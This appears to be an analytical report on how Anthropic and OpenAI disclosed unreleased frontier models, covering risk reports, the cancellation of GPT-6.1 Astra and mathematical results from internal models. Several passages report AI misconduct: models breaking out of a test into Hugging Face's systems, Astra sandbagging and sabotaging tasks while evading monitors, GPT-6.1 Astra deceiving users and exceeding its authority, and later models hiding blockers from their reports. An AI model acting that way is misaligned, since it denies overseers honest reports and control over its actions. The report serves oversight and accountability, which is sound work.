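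The discussion has to cover the model's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Section 3.1 does not require Anthropic to explain why it is withholding a model, who can use the model or what would lead to its release.

### Whether Anthropic broke the rules in April

On 7 April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the required discussion of Mythos Preview. By then its staff and many of its launch partners had been using the model for weeks.

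In the update, Anthropic considered six ways the model might cause serious harm on its own, such as putting hidden weaknesses into code or poisoning the training data of later models. It estimated how likely the model was to attempt such an action and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors made Mythos Preview dangerous, but wrote that this standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

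A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the update was probably late under the public-deployment rule and possibly also under the 30-day rule.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic cited the rule on publicly deploying a "significantly more capable" model and wrote that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. But on 7 April only about 50 chosen organisations were getting the model. The post argues that if giving it to them counted as public deployment, then giving it to the launch partners weeks earlier should have counted too, and the discussion was due then. It adds that these partners, which include Microsoft and Google, were close to the worst places to put a model that might misbehave, because a failure there could affect almost the whole internet.

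One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public, which Mythos Preview never had. On this view, Anthropic may have copied the passage in the system card from an earlier card, or written it while it still planned a general release. That is plausible, but it would mean that the policy has no specific rule for a model in use at 50 outside organisations, or at the 200 or so that eventually had access. Another commenter criticised this defence, arguing that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it does not want people to hold it to them.

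The case under the 30-day rule is weaker. If Anthropic had determined on 24 February that Mythos Preview was in scope, it would have had to publish by about 25 March. Publishing on 7 April complied with the rule only if Anthropic determined this on 8 March or later, or never did. According to the post, Anthropic does not state plainly in its documents whether the model was in scope.

Much depends on how "significant" is interpreted. Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that "above and beyond" calls for a comparison, so a clear increase over the public models would be enough. The author was less convinced, because "significant" could also mean the increase must be large in absolute terms. Mythos Preview also worked extensively as an autonomous agent inside Anthropic, sometimes with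 little human involvement. The author guessed that Anthropic would not describe this as large-scale, fully autonomous research, but thought someone reasonably could.

The author concluded that Anthropic had "probably messed up" on public deployment and that the 30-day question was unclear. The post calls most of this nitpicking that matters mainly as evidence of whether the company can follow its own checklist. It suggests that Anthropic count any use outside the company as public deployment and decide whether a model is in scope before staff start using it. Anthropic did not reply in the thread.

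The delay lasted only weeks and the update contained no urgent warning, so publishing it earlier might have changed little. But readers could not establish from the documents whether Anthropic had kept its rules, because the policy did not define public deployment and the company had not published the date of any determination.

### How later versions changed the wording

Anthropic revised section 3.1 five days before it announced Mythos Preview. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), an internal model is in scope if it poses significant risks beyond those of "models that are covered by a prior Risk Report". The earlier version compared internal models with the company's public models. In its changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.1's two text changes as minor.

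The new comparison could still change when Anthropic must report an internal model. Suppose that Anthropic builds three internal models, each slightly riskier than the last, and releases none of them. Under version 3.0, it would compare the third with its public models, and the total difference might be significant. Under version 3.1, once a Risk Report has covered the second model, Anthropic need only compare the third with the second, and that difference may be too small to require reporting. The change can also widen the duty, because Anthropic no longer compares internal models with public models that are too new to be covered by a Risk Report.

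Version 3.2, dated 29 April, authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in force by the time of the August report. Since February, the company had changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to the Russian technology site ixbt in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the weapons threshold used to apply to models that significantly help attackers and now applies only to those that can functionally replace scarce human expertise. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both tied the reporting of internal models to these thresholds. If version 3.4 does too, the narrower weapons threshold means Anthropic has to report fewer internal models.

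### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, lists the three kinds of risk in the report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts in ways that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable or that break Anthropic's written principles for it.

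The report mentions two unreleased models, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Anthropic Risk Report* summarises what Anthropic wrote about them. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even internally. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and noticeably better for internal work, but the improvement is smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

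Two measurements give different impressions of the size of that improvement. On Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many capability tests, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The gap was larger on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers:

| Model | Score on the research test | Access |
|---|---|---|
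| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | Chosen organisations |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | Chosen organisations |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | Anthropic only |

Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 but only 8 points higher than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so the score does not depend only on general ability, and the 8-point gap is the safer measure of how much Anthropic gained. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic did not give Model 2 many general skills because it wanted the model for a narrower purpose, which would explain why Model 2 did better on research than on the index.

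Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that researchers use it to write software, generate AI training data and automate other engineering tasks. These uses matter for safety because the August report lists poisoned training data and hidden weaknesses in code among the eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. A withheld model that produces data for its successors could affect products the public later buys.

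Anthropic checked Model 2's alignment before approving it for internal use and did not find it worse than that of Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. The company did not run its full set of tests, because it did not intend to release the model.

This makes sense for some tests. If no outsider can use a model, there is less reason to measure how often it would help a stranger make a weapon. It makes less sense for misalignment tests, because Anthropic argues in the same report that internal use is more likely than external use to lead to a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Xataka does not say which tests the company skipped, so the omission may have been harmless.

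Anthropic also had trouble interpreting some of the tests it did run. It would consider automated research a serious risk if AI doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to speed up the work. Anthropic concluded that this had not happened, but with less confidence than in earlier reports. Its models now scored too high on its most concrete tests of this kind for those tests to measure further improvement.

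### An exploratory model or a dangerous one

Some press coverage presented Model 2 as another Mythos Preview, a model too dangerous to release. Xataka wrote that Anthropic considered it too powerful for the public. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), part of an AI incident monitor, attributed the decision not to release it to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The page labels this summary as AI-generated and states that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

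In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic said that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" as part of its standard research, and that Model 2 was one of them.

The sentence in the Risk Report partly supports Anthropic's version. Axios quotes it as "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally", which does not mention danger. But it does not show that the company never meant to release the model, and "currently" allows for a change of plan.

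The skipped tests are better evidence, because if Anthropic skipped them on the grounds that it did not plan to release Model 2, it decided against release before it could have known the results. The company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but it attributed this to recent incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Some of the coverage seems to have assumed a causal link between the higher rating and the unreleased model.

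Anthropic's explanation is therefore the more likely one, although "exploratory" understates how heavily its staff use the model. Outsiders also cannot rule out other motives. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be specialised for internal work, that it may be too capable or dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may have worried about speeding up other developers. The company could have prevented much of the confusion by adding one sentence of explanation to the report, instead of leaving it to a statement to a news outlet.

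### What Anthropic left out

Section 3.5 of the policy covers redactions. In the April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave two grounds for removing text: that it would make misuse more likely, and that it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Technical employees and an internal Stress-Testing Team could read the full version, and the company promised it to some external reviewers. It asked all of the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

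Footnotes in the April update help readers by marking where some material is missing and on what ground. For example, Anthropic removed material on its experience with earlier models and on how it checks its training environments to protect intellectual property. The second ground is much harder to judge than the first, because the company weighs its own commercial interest against the public's and does not publish its reasoning.

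The August report is also redacted, and Anthropic notes in it that the policy's rules on the scope and transparency of redactions have changed since February. One omission is known because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review how candid the report was. According to ixbt, the model found the report mostly frank but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

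Few companies would print such a comment about their own report. But a review by Anthropic's own model is not independent, and readers learn from it that an important incident is missing but not what happened.

### Detailed but late

The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not worked on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors used these platforms, and The Next Web reported that 133 million of their chats ran without the filters. According to ixbt, a setting intended only for Anthropic's employees had switched off the filters and the logging, so the conversations never reached the company's monitoring systems.

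Anthropic later used another of its models to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as suspicious. More than 750 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. The company found no clear malicious use, but it acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

In a related incident, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that several contractors had exploited a weakness to obtain a key that gave them access to its models, including Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview ran without the biological filters for about two weeks. That same month, the company announced that it was limiting the model to chosen organisations. It disclosed the contractors' access four months later.

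Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading this one, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it did not have to. He is right that the reports have value. They cover fixed subjects regularly, which gives a company repeated chances to correct itself, whereas a one-off announcement tends to cover what the company wants to talk about. For example, Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and six months later it had to explain why it should have.

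A fixed schedule does not ensure that the conclusions are sound, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of the February report. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared. Mowshowitz recommended that it request one next time.

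The other weakness is the possible delay before a new model is reported. The next Risk Report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027 under the three-to-six-month rule. In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still referred readers to the August report for the reasons behind its misalignment risk rating. A model that entered internal use on 16 July, one day after the August report's cut-off, might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, unless Anthropic determined that it was in scope and published a discussion within 30 days.

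## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: an early warning and a cancelled release

In August and September 2026, OpenAI told the public about two unreleased models. It warned about GPT-6 Astra while still testing the model, 27 days before releasing it. It cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and explained why to reporters.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI disclosed | How |
|---|---|---|
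| 7 August | Astra may have reached the Critical level for hacking | Short statement |
| 18 August | Much of the work on Astra is still paused | Blog post |
| 1 September | Astra has reached the Critical level | Blog post with first test results |
| 3 September | Release begins | Safety overview and system card |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra will not be released | Interview and statements to the press |

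### What the Critical level means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical thresholds for hacking, unlike the policy Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI defines a High model as one that can either develop working remote zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. For example, a High model might write one of the attacks that a gang needs to break into a bank, while a Critical model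 might carry out the whole break-in after being told only to get into the bank's payment system.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so withholding the model is not enough to comply. The safeguards must stop attackers from misusing the model, and must detect and contain harmful actions that it takes without permission. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and may release a Critical model once it believes they do.

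### The warning of 7 August

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It published a statement the next day, saying it wanted to be transparent with the public and with people working on safety and security. It was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

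The warning came early relative to OpenAI's test results, but perhaps not relative to the model's use. OpenAI did not disclose when it had trained Astra or when its staff had started using it, whereas Anthropic had given the date when internal use of Mythos Preview began. OpenAI also did not explicitly announce a delay. It gave the news first to Axios, whose *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the news as a delay. OpenAI itself confirmed on 1 September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

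In between, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new controls. Since 7 August the company had monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent. A significant number of training and testing jobs for Astra were still paused.

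OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, so the Astra finding was not the only cause. OpenAI said that Astra had no part in the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that another unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, played a key role.

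### Speaking before testing is complete

An early warning gives others more time to prepare, but OpenAI named no vulnerable software and gave no release date, so security teams could do only general work, such as checking their backups. ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, told organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. It appeared on 4 September, after OpenAI had confirmed the Critical level and begun the release. Others may have acted sooner, but the bulletin responded to the confirmation, not the early warning.

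The notice also gave outsiders, including legislators and researchers, almost four weeks to object or ask what safeguards Astra would need while the decision was still open. By contrast, OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts only on launch day. At least one congressional office, that of Rep. Lieu, posted a press report about the Astra notice.

A company that warns early may turn out to be wrong. OpenAI limited this risk by claiming only that it could not rule out Critical as of 7 August, which would still have been true if later tests had placed Astra at High. But the public may not distinguish this from a claim that Astra was Critical, and an unconfirmed warning could still make the next one less credible.

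Readers in August could not judge how likely the warning was to be right, because OpenAI published no scores and did not name the tests it had run. Ali (2026) made this complaint in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private* two days after the statement. OpenAI could hardly have avoided the problem entirely, since waiting for publishable evidence would have used up most of the notice period. But it could have named the tests and given a date for the results.

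The warning may also have served as publicity, since it named an upcoming product and suggested that the product was exceptionally strong. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company welcomed customers at the launch to "the AGI era", meaning the era of AI with broadly human-level abilities. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a perfect score on a test of writing exploits among the model's achievements, so in September the company was promoting an ability that had been a reason for delay in August. But the company also paused work and paid for a great deal of monitoring, and that expense counts against the publicity explanation. Outsiders know about those costs only from OpenAI, but the company's later confirmation and the limits it placed on the released model make it unlikely that the warning was merely promotional.

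Announcing the model also created a security risk. In the same statement that alerted potential thieves to a model worth stealing, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its work did not yet meet the new security standard. If OpenAI had finished moving that work to the standard before the announcement, the public would have had less notice, but the weights might have been safer when the news came out.

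### The evidence published on 1 September

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen that benchmark's flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine made public more recently. On this test, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and discovered and used two zero-day flaws in the process. OpenAI was reporting both to the maintainers.

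Experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several new flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

These abilities are serious, but the published evidence fits the definition of Critical only loosely. The first condition requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks by Astra on one browser and one operating system, without naming either. The definition also rules out any human intervention, while OpenAI wrote only that Astra could work without a person guiding each step. OpenAI may have had stronger results that it did not publish, or it may have classified the model cautiously. Caution would be reasonable, since treating a High model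 as Critical takes extra time and money, while treating a Critical model as High could leave a dangerous model poorly guarded.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch the prompts that the model did not refuse. It did not report in the post how many would get past all the safeguards together, or how many it was prepared to accept.

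Another test imitated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave each model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's launch page gave a figure of 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in what appears to be the same test or a close variant. The comparison favours Astra with either figure, but OpenAI does not explain the difference on either page.

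### A general release without the strongest functions

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it over the following days. The general version could do defensive work such as checking code for security flaws but blocked more advanced tasks such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI kept the advanced functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to security professionals through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

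OpenAI therefore withheld an ability and released the model, as it had with voice cloning. This let ordinary customers use Astra for writing or programming without waiting for the company to settle who could be trusted with exploits. But they could not reproduce all the hacking results, because OpenAI had measured performance on the newer V8 flaws with Daybreak Blue access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

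On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a weakness in one of the safeguards. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI noted that these results came mainly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

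Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had listed chain-of-thought monitoring among the protections for Astra without mentioning that it had become less reliable. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the non-profit Nightingale, told Axios for *AI models are becoming unknowable* that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". OpenAI replied that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that the company had not intended this. If OpenAI had disclosed the problem in August, when it was describing the new monitoring in detail, outside researchers could have questioned the safeguard before the release.

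OpenAI's full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out the same day and includes evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. According to its change log, on 22 September OpenAI corrected the health benchmark results it had published at launch and added scores from updated alignment tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancellation explained to reporters

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, it confirmed that it would not, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

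The public learned most of the details from a *Wall Street Journal* report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. CNBC also quoted a statement from Jain, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) credits the *New York Times*. OpenAI was evidently cooperating with the coverage, whereas a leak had revealed Mythos Preview in March. But the news accounts had no equivalent of *Path to Astra* to draw on and relied on Jain's remarks and on reporting.

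*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, Reporter.gr's Greek retelling of the *Journal* report, adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

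Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from becoming lazy. Suppose a user asks for an updated sales report and the model cannot open one of the files. A lazy model gives up at once. A model that oversteps its authority might get the figures by logging in to another service without asking. A deceptive one might leave the old figures and tell the user the report is up to date. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but worsened on overstepping its authority and on deception.

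This was awkward for OpenAI because only 25 days earlier it had presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and emphasised how well it stayed within its authorised scope. The cancellation showed that the company could lose this improvement in a single update. It also suggests that OpenAI was applying a real standard, since it gave up a stronger product shortly before an event where it has often launched new ones. It is harder to tell how strict the standard was, because Jain's published remarks include no scores and "didn't quite" could mean a narrow failure or be a polite way of describing a bad one.

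### Whether staff kept using the cancelled model

Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as telling CNBC that OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users", but had "an extremely high bar" for shipping. Jain did not say in the quoted remarks whether employees would continue to use GPT-6.1 Astra.

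The statement implies that a model could be good enough for internal use but not for release. That would make sense if the concern were misuse, since OpenAI can vet its employees more closely than its customers. But an employee who gives the model a programming task may receive a false account of the work, just as a customer may. And a model that oversteps its authority could do more damage in the company's research code than in a customer's spreadsheet.

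OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that Astra and similar models had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. The rule may also have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public does not know whether that model passed, or whether OpenAI withdrew it from staff after finding the faults.

The two models compare as follows on the five items a developer can disclose:

| Item | GPT-6 Astra, before release | GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September |
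|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Yes, 27 days ahead | Yes, with the cancellation |
| What it can do | Possible Critical rating, then test results | General description, no scores |
| Why OpenAI was holding it back | Hacking ability, and safeguards that needed strengthening | Deception and exceeding its authority |
| Who had access | Staff and planned outside testers, mostly unnamed | Not stated |
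| What would change the decision | Adequate safeguards, in OpenAI's judgement | Not stated |

OpenAI gave a clear reason in both cases but said little else about GPT-6.1 Astra, perhaps because it saw no need to prepare the public for a model it was not going to sell. According to Reporter.gr, the company intended to focus on making later, more capable models safe.

### Both models since October

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale and launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on professional tasks and cost developers 20 per cent less per token. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable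 systems after a brief pause, and had cut off their internet access before doing so.

Both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, reached the Critical level for hacking. So did a version for everyday conversation, dated 23 November, which went to paying ChatGPT customers, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. By the end of November, the rating that had justified a special public warning in August applied to several products on sale. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so the public cannot tell from the rating how much more dangerous each new model is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level.

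OpenAI further restricted access to the strongest hacking functions with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the company planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red.

GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased, but OpenAI sold other models of the same generation. OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

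One of the faults that Jain had described partly reappeared in the models that replaced GPT-6.1 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A section of the card headed "Blocker Deception" covers this behaviour. The fault may be much milder than the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release. But without scores for the cancelled model, customers cannot tell whether OpenAI had largely fixed the problem by November or had become more willing to accept it.

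## Unreleased models known through results, incidents and staff

A developer can show the public what an unreleased model does without presenting the model itself. OpenAI has published mathematical proofs from models it did not name, and described misconduct by one of them in a safety post. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have told a reporter about internal models that they consider too dangerous to sell. Each time, outsiders learned that a strong model existed but saw only one aspect of it.

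### A gold-medal score in July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. It worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or other tools, and three former medallists graded its written proofs. Prediction markets had given an AI less than a 20 per cent chance of winning gold by the end of the year, though on slightly stricter criteria.

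OpenAI described the model as a general reasoning system that used a lot of computing power while answering. It did not disclose the cost per problem or how the model differed from its predecessors, both of which the AI critic Gary Marcus asked about. In late August, Delaney and Acharya wrote that OpenAI would not release the model for months, although it had just launched GPT-5.

Olympiad problems have known answers, so experts can easily mark a written solution. But the score came from an internal test, not from the competition's judges. Customers may also learn little about the eventual product from an internal model's score. The Decoder notes that the released version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did worse on one benchmark than the preview version OpenAI submitted for testing.

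### From single results to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI repeatedly published mathematical work by unreleased models in 2026. In February it shared an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, and in May it announced that another internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra produced these results, which OpenAI published six days before warning that the model might be dangerous. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but had not said how many others it had spent $2,000 on without success.

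On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post of 21 September, the company began training the model on 28 August, so the public learned of it 11 days later. By contrast, OpenAI published nothing about GPT-4's training until seven months after it ended.

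OpenAI added in its September post that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which ones or when it would publish the solutions. Researchers working on an open problem therefore could not tell whether OpenAI already had a proof.

OpenAI had asked several mathematicians to form an external advisory board. They instead set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent, unpaid group with no power over any company's decisions. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 survey responses, AGMAI first asks developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If they continue, the group wants them to publish promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math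 problems solved by its unreleased model*.

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It rejected AGMAI's first request, arguing in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that testing internal models on science helps it develop tools for scientists. It met the others in part:

| What outsiders wanted to know | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
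| Which model | "An internal frontier model", without a name |
| Prompts | None |
| Computing power | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for the average result |
| Failed attempts | The number of problems posed, roughly 4,000 |
| Reasoning | Summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Human help | A fixed procedure for most results, with some exceptions |

Disclosing the number of problems posed was a real improvement on the August post. OpenAI published about nine families of results for every 100 problems. This is not a success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant and one family can contain several results. The figure for computing power covers only the results, not all the attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts had taken three hours, the total would have been 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family.

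On human help, The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that a single AI agent, answering a single prompt, produced nearly all the results. The exceptions include one of the most striking, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. People also edited the paper on that result for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

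Checking has been uneven. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By mid-October about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026)). Readers depend on specialists to check the rest, in papers that can be very hard to follow. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown a paper on one of his favourite problems "straight into the bin".

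A Lean proof may not verify the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a Cambridge-led study that found OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not match the written proof. The lead researcher thought the code did solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs.

OpenAI disclosed even less about a result it announced on 26 October. It said its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they release it, the announcement is as hard to check as Anthropic's claims about unpatched software flaws were in April.

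OpenAI wrote in its October post that it was working to responsibly release the model behind the 722 manuscripts, but it gave no date or conditions. The post contains nothing about the model's hacking ability, its safety tests or its use by staff. Mills still described the model as unreleased on 24 November.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers and, if true, tightly limits how far the primes can stray from their expected distribution. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and nearly all are wrong. Alpöge published this one as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper.

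Volunteers checked the code within a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" in the proof after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched. Without this step, flawless code might prove a slightly different and much easier theorem.
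- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. A bug in one of them is unlikely to appear in all the others.

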